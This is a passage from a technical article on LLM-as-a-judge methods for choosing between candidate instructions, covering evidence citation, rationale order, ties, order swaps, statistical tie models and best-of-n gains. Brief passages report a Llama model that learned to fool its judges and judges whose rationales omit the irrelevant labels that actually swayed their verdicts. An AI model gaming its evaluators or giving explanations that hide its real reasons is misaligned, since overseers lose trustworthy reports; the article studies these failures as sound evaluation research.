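If the judge gives 80% to "satisfied" and 10% to each of the others, w is 0.38 and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.69. The same verdict without valid evidence leaves the score at 0.5.

A solution's total is the product of its scores on the hard criteria. A solution that scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3 on three criteria has a higher average than one that scores 0.7 on all three (0.76 against 0.70), but a lower product (0.29 against 0.34). One very low score lowers a product more than it lowers an average, which is useful when every constraint is essential. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that the product isn't the probability that all the criteria hold.

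The judge then compares the two leading solutions on one criterion at a time, in both orders. The prompt instructs it to act as a skeptical auditor and includes the problem, the criterion, examples of what would support or refute it, and a numbered list of evidence from each solution, such as passages of code and test results. The prompt also states that the labels A and B don't indicate quality and that "agent claims are not proof", which helps guard against candidates that praise themselves.

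The judge writes a brief reason, then the numbers of the records it relies on, then A, B or T. To choose A or B, it must cite at least one record from each solution. T covers both a tie and missing evidence.

For the train requests, the criterion would be the ban on price, and the refuting examples might be "budget" and "how much". The judge would cite "in the cheapest class" from the second request. Citing the first would be harder because no single phrase shows that a text omits price, so the builder would have to enter the whole request as one record. That works for a 22-word request, but with a standing prompt of several pages, the judge could cite the whole text without having read it closely.

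In either case, a program can check that each phrase the judge quotes occurs in the candidate. This catches invented evidence, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a genuine quotation.

The full system was tested against a selection-only method in 16 settings, covering two models and eight benchmarks. It was more accurate in nine, equally accurate in four and less accurate in three. These results include the effect of the repairs, so they don't measure the contribution of the comparison prompt alone.

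### Giving the judge a reference

The prompt for the train requests gives the judge no outside reference to compare the two candidates with. An experiment from Alibaba offers some indirect evidence that a reference helps. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, describe a method called AIR that starts with a web document. A large model writes a simple instruction that the document could answer, and a smaller model responds to it. The large model, acting as judge, compares the response with the document and adds a constraint to the instruction that would bring the response closer to the document. This repeats up to five times.

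The researchers tried three ways of producing the constraints: writing them directly with no judging, judging against a response from the large model, and judging against the document. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on each resulting set. The table shows the percentage of test items in the FollowBench benchmark on which the trained model met every constraint.

| Source of the constraints | First version | Second version |
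|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Written without a judge | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| Judge with a model's response as reference | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| Judge with the document as reference | 52.3 | 54.2 |

Adding a judge raised scores by 3 to 4 points, and using the human-written document instead of a model's response raised them by another 1.1 to 3.5. On a benchmark of general instructions, using the document barely changed the first version's score (19.7 with it, 20.0 without) but raised the second's from 17.0 to 20.5.

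AIR's judge improves a single instruction, so the result doesn't transfer directly to choosing between two. It does suggest trying a few genuine messages from travellers in the prompt, which would give the judge a standard for what a real one sounds like.

### Rationales before and after the verdict

Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the judge's rationale can influence its verdict only if the rationale comes first. Otherwise, the rationale can only justify a verdict already given. For example, a judge that has just quoted "cheapest" under the requirement about price is more likely to choose the other request.

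Writing the rationale first lets the judge correct its initial choice but doesn't ensure that it will. The judge may favour the power-socket request from the start and write a paragraph justifying it.

In reasoning models, the order of the verdict and explanation is even less informative about when the model decided. These models reason at length before the visible answer begins, so even a verdict in the first line may follow a lot of deliberation. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) points out that a verdict that appears after an explanation does not prove that the model decided after reasoning.

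Some builders leave out the rationale. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judges return a verdict and a probability for every permitted label, and the highest probability serves as the judge's confidence. This takes little compute, and builders can use the confidence to pick out doubtful cases, but the output doesn't explain why a candidate lost.

In *EvalAssist*, by contrast, the judge writes a free-form assessment before giving its verdict, and the user sees a short summary of the assessment as the explanation. More than 700 people at IBM had used the tool by 2025. In user studies, participants found the explanations more useful for single-text assessments than for pairwise comparisons.

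### Whether writing a rationale improves accuracy

The most direct comparison of prompts is in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026). He had five models judge 400 pairs of chatbot responses that humans had already judged. The baseline was a minimal prompt. The alternatives were running each pair in both orders, scoring the responses on a rubric of five general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, analysing them step by step before the verdict, and all three together. The table gives agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

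| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.502 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.463 |

Reasoning before judging raised Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement from 58.0% to 65.2%. For the other four judges, kappa rose by only between 0.004 and 0.033, which could be chance with 400 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed with any of the prompts.

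Part of Claude's gain probably came from picking a winner more often. It declared 98 ties with the baseline prompt, but only 14 when it reasoned first. People declared 97 ties, so the baseline number was about right, though apparently many of those ties were on the wrong pairs.

Soumik also used 200 pairs in which one response follows its instruction and the other merely looks more attractive. These pairs are closer to the choice between the two train requests. When the models reasoned before judging, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 3 points, Llama's rose by 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 83.5%. Only Claude's gain was statistically significant.

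These figures are limited in three ways. The baseline prompt already asked for a reason, so the comparison is between a brief reason and a full analysis. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The rubric listed general qualities, so its weak results are not evidence against judging by specific constraints.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they gave a verdict without first writing any explanation. On hard pairs, Qwen3 30B became much less stable, while DeepSeek V3 stayed about as stable or even improved. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

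Wen and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of two reasoning models. GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when checking constraints, but from 0.270 to 0.253 when choosing the better of two responses overall. Qwen3 32B's score fell much less than GLM-4.6's when checking constraints (from 0.285 to 0.253) and slightly more in the overall choice (from 0.129 to 0.106). If GLM-4.6 is typical, reasoning matters most for the constraint-by-constraint checking that the prompt at the start of this section requires.

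Liu and colleagues, whose Llama model learned to fool its judges, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Before any extra training, these models agreed more with a stronger judge when they reasoned first. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was an exception, but it often skipped the reasoning even when reasoning mode was on. After Liu and colleagues trained the models on the stronger judge's scores, reasoning first made much less difference.

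Asking a recent reasoning model for a more elaborate rationale does little to improve its agreement with human preferences. Singh gave 1,500 pairs of responses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning switched on. One prompt asked the models to explain their choice, and the other required them to list criteria and exact evidence from both responses first. Agreement with human preferences went from 75.3% with the first prompt to 76.0% with the second for Claude, and from 75.8% to 75.6% for GPT-5. The second prompt also made Claude write almost 50% more. A builder may still want the evidence for the record, but asking for it is unlikely to improve the verdicts.

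### Whether the rationale reflects what drove the verdict

A rationale can be fluent and sensible and still leave out the real cause of the verdict. To test for this, researchers add irrelevant information to the prompt, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the rationale includes that information.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of texts. In one test, they dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 points on 100 pairs of creative texts. Neither model's rationales mentioned the dates. Labels naming an expert, a person or a language model as the author also shifted verdicts, and the rationales almost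 never mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same kind of labels, found no mentions of them in the rationales.

Two models mentioned the dates more often in their rationales on the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of them and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Mentioning the dates evidently didn't remove their influence, since the models' choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, their choices shifted almost as much, but they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of their rationales.

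The models in that study are fairly old, and the output format put the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't influence the choice. Putting the reason first might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, define the ideal precisely. If r is the verdict, X the texts and C any irrelevant label, a sound judge satisfies

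Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X),

so the label makes no difference once the texts are fixed. The same should hold for measurable features of the rationale, because a label can change the wording of an explanation even when the verdict stays the same. They tested judges on summaries with true labels, false labels, meaningless badges and no labels, and found that both verdicts and explanations followed the labels.

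In their remedy, the judge writes notes with quotations on each criterion, the system freezes the notes, and the judge then scores and ranks the texts from the notes alone. They report that this made judges much less sensitive to labels.

Singh tested almost the same idea. In his version, one call wrote down evidence without naming a winner, and a second call chose a winner after seeing only those notes. Agreement with human preferences fell to 71.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5, 4 to 6 points lower than when a single call listed evidence and chose. The verdict also changed more often when the responses swapped places. For Claude, this happened on 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% with the ordinary prompt. Writing notes on each response in a separate call lowered agreement further, to 67.3% for Claude and 69.2% for GPT-5.

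The two findings are compatible, because Tapwal and colleagues measured resistance to labels and Singh measured agreement with people. Frozen notes keep some irrelevant information out of the final decision, but they also lose relevant details. If the notes describe the power-socket request as "asks for a class with a table and a socket", they omit the word "cheapest" and give no basis for rejecting the request in the last step. A builder who controls the prompt can solve this more easily by leaving out the labels and letting the judge see the full texts when it decides.

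Rationales are still useful. Singh had a second model compare Claude's rationales under the ordinary prompt with the reasons people had given for the same pairs. Only 2.0% contained unsupported claims about the texts, although about a quarter missed the point that had decided people's choices. A rationale's claims about the candidates are therefore usually true, and a builder can check them against the texts. For example, finding the word "cheapest" in one request disproves the claim that neither request mentions money. To learn whether a label or the order of the candidates swayed the judge, the builder has to change that label or order and run the comparison again.

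## What happens when the judge declares a tie

The prompt for the two train requests allows the judge to answer "tie", but a tie can mean four things. The two candidates may be equally good, in which case the builder can keep either. Both may break the same essential constraint, in which case the builder should keep neither. The judge may lack the information to choose, such as whether asking for "second class" counts as an indirect mention of price. Finally, the judge may pick a different winner when the candidates swap places. The judge doesn't answer "tie" in this last case, so a program has to detect it by comparing the answers from two calls.

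### Why "both fail" needs its own answer

Suppose the judge had to compare the power-socket request, which asks for the "cheapest" class, with this one:

> I'm after a budget-friendly train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May, ideally before lunch.

Both requests mention price, which breaks requirement 1, the only essential constraint. Since neither meets it better than the other, a careful judge answers "tie" on it. The prompt then lets requirement 2 decide, so the judge picks whichever request sounds more like a real traveller, and the builder receives a clear verdict in favour of an unacceptable request. The judge has followed the prompt correctly, because the prompt included no check that either request was acceptable.

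Two more sentences in the prompt would fix this:

> If both requests mention price, make your overall verdict "neither". If you cannot tell whether a request mentions price, answer "unclear".

Many judges use a single tie label for several of these cases. The training data for *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a small judge model, includes ties that mean "equally good (or bad)". *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judges to declare a tie when two texts are equally good, when they are "similarly flawed", and when the judge is uncertain. Such a label does little harm if the aim is to find out which text people prefer, but a builder can't use it to decide what to keep.

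### Forced choice or a tie option

The alternative to allowing ties is to accept only A or B. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) skips the written answer and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. For prompts that ask for ratings, it compares expected scores. Exact ties occurred in 0.15% of judgements.

Forcing a judge to choose brings out slight preferences, which can be informative and would be lost if it declared a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately, many pairs received equal scores. When it compared the two responses directly and was allowed to declare a tie, it did so on only 3.9% of all pairs. Among the pairs with equal scores, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%.

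When the judge has to pick a winner, its verdict looks the same whether the gap between the candidates is large, tiny or absent, and it can't show that both fail. If the candidates are equal, the choice has to depend on something irrelevant.

Even when a judge is allowed to call a tie, it often chooses based on irrelevant details. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added citations to answers to factual questions without adding new content. With a plain prompt that allowed ties, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 86% of comparisons and called a tie in the other 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash called a tie about half the time. Both called a tie every time when the two answers were identical, so they could use the option, but the added citations often led them to pick one answer instead.

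### How often judges call ties, and how wording changes that

Judges rarely declare ties when asked for an overall preference in ordinary wording. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on 4.25% of questions, counting ties between two poor responses. It agreed with people on clear winners more often than a rival method based on the facts in each response, but it also more often picked the response that people had rejected (1,102 times against 817). The researchers attribute this to how rarely it declared ties.

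Ai and colleagues tested eight more recent judges on pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When asked which response they preferred overall, the judges called ties on 0% to 4.4% of pairs, even though the prompt told them to call a tie when uncertain. When the advertisement was unlabelled and they were asked which version kept the rest of the response more useful, the tie rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5.4 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the judges had the same instructions, so a builder who changes judges may get a very different number of ties.

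The judges also missed most of the ties that people saw. GPT-5.4 found 3% to 4% of them, and Gemini, the best on unlabelled advertisements, found 38%. GPT-5.4 was still among the most accurate judges overall, so high accuracy doesn't mean that a judge is good at finding ties. Training a small model, Qwen3 8B, on human verdicts raised the share of human ties it found from 22% to 53% for unlabelled advertisements and from 6% to 21% for labelled ones.

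The wording of the prompt has a very large effect on how often a judge declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers with a real gap, in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. In another 100 pairs the answers were nearly equal, and people called a tie on 96. The table shows how often the judges called a tie under three prompts. The plain prompt asks for the better answer overall. The tiebreaker prompt tells the judge to put correctness first, then break ties on completeness and specific reasoning, but not on citations or style. The strict prompt requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion.

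| Judge | Real gap, plain | Real gap, tiebreaker | Real gap, strict | Nearly equal, plain | Nearly equal, tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% | 98% | 32% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 28.5% | 89% | 51.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 21% | 85% | 70% | 99% |

The strict prompt tells the judge to ignore the gap that separates the answers, so the strict column mostly shows whether the judge followed instructions. The tiebreaker columns are more useful. GPT-5.5 called ties almost exactly where people did. Claude and DeepSeek called ties on the nearly equal pairs but also on many pairs with a real gap. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs with a real gap, and people had called a tie on only 5 of those.

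For the train requests, the equivalent of the strict prompt would be "answer tie if neither request mentions price", which would discard every difference in realism. A builder should therefore state which differences may break a tie, as the prompt for the train requests does, and test the wording on pairs with and without a known gap.

### A statistical model of ties

Statisticians have studied ties in paired comparisons for decades, and two of their models lead to different expectations about what a tie option does. Both give each candidate a strength, π. The model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970 adds a number, ν, for how readily the judge calls ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the probabilities for candidates i and j as

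P(i wins) = πᵢ / D,  
P(j wins) = πⱼ / D,  
P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / D,

where D = πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ), so that the three add up to 1.

The older model, by Rao and Kupper (1967), treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains. It uses a number κ, which is at least 1 and grows with the size of the difference that the judge can miss:

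P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + κπⱼ).

The formula for j is the same with the two strengths exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Suppose the window-seat request has a strength of 4 and the power-socket request a strength of 1. Without a tie option, the window-seat request wins 80% of the time. The table compares the two models with ν and κ set so that each gives a tie 22% of the time.

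| Model | Better request wins | Worse request wins | Tie | Decided verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties allowed | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Davidson (ν = 0.71) | 62% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Rao–Kupper (κ = 2) | 67% | 11% | 22% | 86% |

In Davidson's model, ties replace the same proportion of correct and incorrect verdicts, so the odds between the two requests stay at 4 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this to a principle of rational choice that Davidson wanted to preserve and that the Rao–Kupper model breaks. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties replace a larger share of the incorrect verdicts than of the correct ones, so the remaining verdicts are more reliable. To find out which model better describes a judge, a builder can run the same labelled pairs with and without the tie option. If the decided verdicts are no more accurate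 with the tie option, it only reduces the number of pairs that get a verdict.

Both models make ties most likely between candidates of equal strength, and human verdicts on language models follow that pattern. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the typical tie rate rose to 21% among the most closely matched pairs of language models. However, neither tie model can represent a verdict that both candidates fail. Multiplying both strengths by a hundred leaves every probability unchanged, so two excellent candidates have the same chance of a tie as two useless ones.

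With more than two candidates, a common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that a model with explicit ties is more natural. But the choice doesn't affect the ranking when every candidate faces every other equally often. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Davidson's model, which includes ties explicitly, then ranks candidates in the same order as giving two points for a win and one for a tie.

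### Asking in both orders

Many builders run each comparison twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, and accept a winner only if both verdicts agree. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time in each order, one candidate is always better, and errors in the two orders are independent. Then

- both verdicts are right for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of pairs,
- both are wrong for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6%,
- and they contradict each other for the remaining 38%.

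Of the 62.5% of pairs with a decision, 90% have the right winner. If the builder settles the remaining 37.5%, the contradictory pairs, by a coin toss, half of them come out right and overall accuracy returns to 75%. The second call has then doubled the number of calls without improving accuracy. It does identify the doubtful pairs, and its value depends on what the builder does with them.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a result close to these figures. Models chose the more relevant of two search results, seeing each pair in both orders. A Gemma model was right both times on 50% of pairs, wrong both times on 6%, and changed its answer with the order on 44%. It was therefore right on 89% of the pairs where its two answers agreed.

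Stronger judges can do worse on this measure because they make the same mistake in both orders. A judge that doesn't connect "cheapest" with price will miss the connection in either order. Suppose a single call is correct 75% of the time. If the errors in the two orders have a correlation of 0.5, the judge is right twice on 66% of pairs, wrong twice on 16%, and inconsistent on 19%. When the two verdicts agree, they are correct 81% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the verdicts always agree, and accuracy stays at 75%.

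Singh's results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often makes the same error in both orders. It agreed with people on 75.3% of pairs, so if its errors in the two orders were independent, swapping the order would have changed its verdict on about 37% of pairs. The swap changed only 10.9%. If its agreement with people was the same in both orders, only 78% of its consistent verdicts matched human preference. Some of the mismatches are probably differences of taste, on which people also disagree.

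When the judge can return a tie on each call, the builder also needs a rule for a candidate that wins in one order and ties in the other. *RICo* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a win when comparing responses from models trained on different sets of instructions. It calls a tie only when both orders tie or each candidate wins once. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) uses much the same rule. Requiring a win in both orders produces more ties.

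A builder with access to the judge's probabilities can use those instead of its verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's preference over both orders and rejects the verdict if the average is too close to even. If the judge gives the window-seat request a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which is weak support. The cut-off is set to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the measured rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. This guarantee depends on new pairs resembling those used to set the cut-off.

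### What to do with a tie

The table applies the 75% example above to 10,000 inputs with two candidates each. The last two rows assume that the second judge is right on 75% of the contradictory pairs and the person on 90%. Both rates may be too high, because these pairs are probably harder than average.

| Rule for contradictory pairs | Instructions kept | Share that are the better candidate | Effect on the mix of inputs |
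|---|---|---|---|
| Keep either at random | 10,000 | 75% | None |
| Keep both | 13,750 | 68% | Tied inputs count twice |
| Drop the input | 6,250 | 90% | Loses inputs with close or hard choices |
| Regenerate until both orders agree | 10,000 | 90% | None, if every input succeeds |
| Ask a second judge | 10,000 | 84% | None |
| Ask a person | 10,000 | 90% | None |

When two candidates are equally good, picking one at random is the right rule, since more effort would not improve the result. The rule fails when both candidates are faulty, because it always adds a faulty instruction to the set. Keeping both can suit training data if they differ in substance, but in a test set it gives some inputs extra weight for no good reason.

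Dropping the input gives clean results but makes the set easier. In the earlier example, the generator meets each constraint nine times in ten. With two candidates, both break at least one constraint for 7% of inputs with three constraints and 32% of inputs with eight. If the two types of input start out equally common, dropping these failures cuts the share of eight-constraint inputs from 50% to 42%. A test built this way would make models look better than they are.

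Regenerating is the best response when both candidates fail, because it keeps the hard inputs. A second pair would reduce the 32% to about 11% if failures were independent, but drafts from one model tend to fail in the same way, so the builder needs a limit on attempts and a rule for inputs that still fail. Regenerating is wasteful when both candidates are already good, and frequent ties between good candidates may mean that they are too alike. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) made similar models share the same random draws while writing, and a GPT-4o judge declared 11% to 24% more ties in the comparisons they reported.

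A second judge makes most sense when the first declares a tie, but it may make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues combined their eight judges by majority vote and matched human verdicts 47.9% of the time for labelled advertisements and 50.4% for unlabelled ones. The best single judges matched them 48.1% and 50.3% of the time. Judges also disagree about what counts as a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) used three judges to compare emotional-support messages. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% after the researchers excluded every comparison that either judge had called a tie. Part of that rise is automatic, because excluding ties removes close cases and one of the three possible verdicts.

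People also agree with each other less often when ties are included. *MindTailor* cites earlier figures of about 63% agreement with ties and 81% without. A person's time is therefore best spent on the "unclear" cases, where an answer can also improve the prompt. For example, once someone has decided whether "second class" counts as a mention of price, the builder can add that rule to the requirement for the judge to apply.

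## Choosing one winner, and how much the choice gains

The gain from keeping the judge's favourite instead of a random candidate depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ in quality, and how closely the judge's ranking follows that quality. A short formula combines these three factors.

### The gain from an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge scores n candidates for one input and the builder keeps the highest scorer. The quality of these candidates follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The scores follow a bell curve too, and the correlation between score and quality is r. If a candidate's score is z standard deviations above the average score, its expected quality is

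μ + r × σ × z.

With r = 0.27, a candidate that scores one standard deviation above the mean is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation better, because most of the difference in scores is noise. It would be a full standard deviation better if r were 1.

The highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve averages 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Calling this number eₙ,

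gain over a random choice = r × σ × eₙ.

A perfect judge has r = 1 and gains σ × eₙ. *Recovery* is the share of that gain that a real judge achieves, so in this model recovery equals r for any number of candidates.

For example, if four candidates have an average quality of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, a random choice gets 60 on average, a perfect judge gets 70.3, and a judge with r = 0.27 gets 62.8. With sixteen candidates, the judge with r = 0.27 still gets only 64.8, less than the 65.6 a perfect judge gets from two. Improving the judge therefore often raises quality more than adding candidates.

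### Overall agreement and agreement within one input

The value 0.27 comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, in which Eddie Landesberg measured how well GPT-5 picks the best of four responses. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with responses from two Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. The reference labels, which were scores that came with the data, are only a proxy for true quality.

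Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many builders would accept, but the correlation was 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

The two correlations differ because some prompts are harder than others. If all four responses to a hard question are poor and all four to an easy one are good, a judge that scores the easy question's responses higher has a high overall correlation, even if it can't rank the four responses to each question. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. Detecting these differences doesn't help a builder choose between train requests written for the same input.

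Recovery was also lower than the 27% the formula predicts, probably mainly because of ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Coarser scales lose more information. In a simulation with the judge's noise held constant, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Builders who use scores should therefore avoid a scale from 1 to 5.

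Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores also breaks many ties. On 500 prompts, five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, although accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two responses when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

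| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery is within about six points of the correlation within prompts, so the formula works well here. It is less reliable on two other datasets, where correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 went with recoveries of 86.7% (choosing from four) and 49.5% (choosing from two). To know the recovery on a particular kind of instruction, a builder has to measure it.

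A judge should be tested on candidates like those it will choose between in practice. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt's candidates, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling similar responses apart.

### Scoring against comparing

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on Landesberg's 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Most of the gain in recovery came from breaking ties, since agreement with the reference on the pairs each method decided rose only from 75.2% to 81.1%.

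Other experiments also favor comparing candidates over scoring them separately. In *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 500 pairs of programs that it had written for programming contests. It was right on 86% of the pairs when it compared the two programs. When it scored them separately, it was right on 59%, mainly because it accepted too many wrong programs. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), judges rated descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. The stronger judge gave so many descriptions either 0 or 9 that half of all pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, 2.7% of pairs tied.

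Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *V1* that comparing solutions works better because a model that scores one at a time has no fixed scale, so a 7 for one solution may not mean the same as a 7 for another. When the model sees both, it only has to decide which is better. In their tests on code and mathematics, choosing by comparison solved up to 10% more problems than choosing by score.

Landesberg's results have important limits, however. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised recovery for both methods. The pairs also tested only a choice between two responses. In a stricter test, the judges chose among four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs, and the advantage of comparison disappeared. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring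 and 68.6% by comparing, and comparing used about twice as many tokens.

These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery by scoring was almost four times as high on them as on the main benchmark, so the exact figures are not very reliable. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts had the opposite result, with 51.3% recovery from comparisons and 20.7% from scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

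A pilot with 24 prompts was closer to what a builder does. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses, GPT-4.1 mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the correlation within prompts was 0.29, but recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the low recovery could be due to chance, but it suggests that using a judge to choose may gain almost nothing when all the candidates come from one model.

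### When comparison favours the more attractive text

Comparing responses can also make a judge's weaknesses worse. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 1,131 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses and 319 misleading pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the judges agreed with people.

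| Judge | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Misleading, scoring | Misleading, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when comparing and on misleading pairs when scoring. A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did better on both kinds when scoring.

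Ties may explain part of the contrast, because they put scoring at a disadvantage mainly on the ordinary pairs. For those pairs, the researchers used the judges' whole-number scores. For the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so exact ties were much less likely.

The researchers read the rationales for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway. They suggest that putting two texts side by side draws attention to superficial qualities, as when an interviewer picks the more fluent speaker for a technical job.

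The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge comment on each response separately and then compare the two using those comments. On misleading pairs, this raised Llama's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.1.

The power-socket request is a misleading candidate in this sense, so it makes sense to judge in two steps. The judge can first check each request separately against the essential constraints, then compare only those that pass. Stronger judges probably need the first step less, since GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points by comparing.

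### From pairs to one winner

With more than two candidates, the builder needs a schedule of comparisons. In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out, so n candidates need n − 1 comparisons. In a round robin, every candidate is compared with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders doubles these numbers.

| Candidates | Calls to score each once | Calls for a knockout in both orders | Calls for a round robin in both orders |
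|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 240 |

A round robin isn't always more accurate than a knockout. Suppose the best of four candidates beats each of the others 75% of the time, the other three are equally good, and all verdicts are independent. The best candidate has to win two comparisons to win a knockout, which happens 56% of the time (0.75²). It also wins 56% of the time in a round robin that breaks ties for first place at random. The round robin's three extra comparisons produce a full ranking but don't make the best candidate more likely to win.

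With eight candidates, the best one wins a knockout 42% of the time and a round robin about 55% of the time. Making each knockout match a best of three would raise the knockout figure to 60%, but only if the judge's errors on repeated comparisons of the same pair were independent, which they often aren't. A round robin at least compares each candidate with different opponents.

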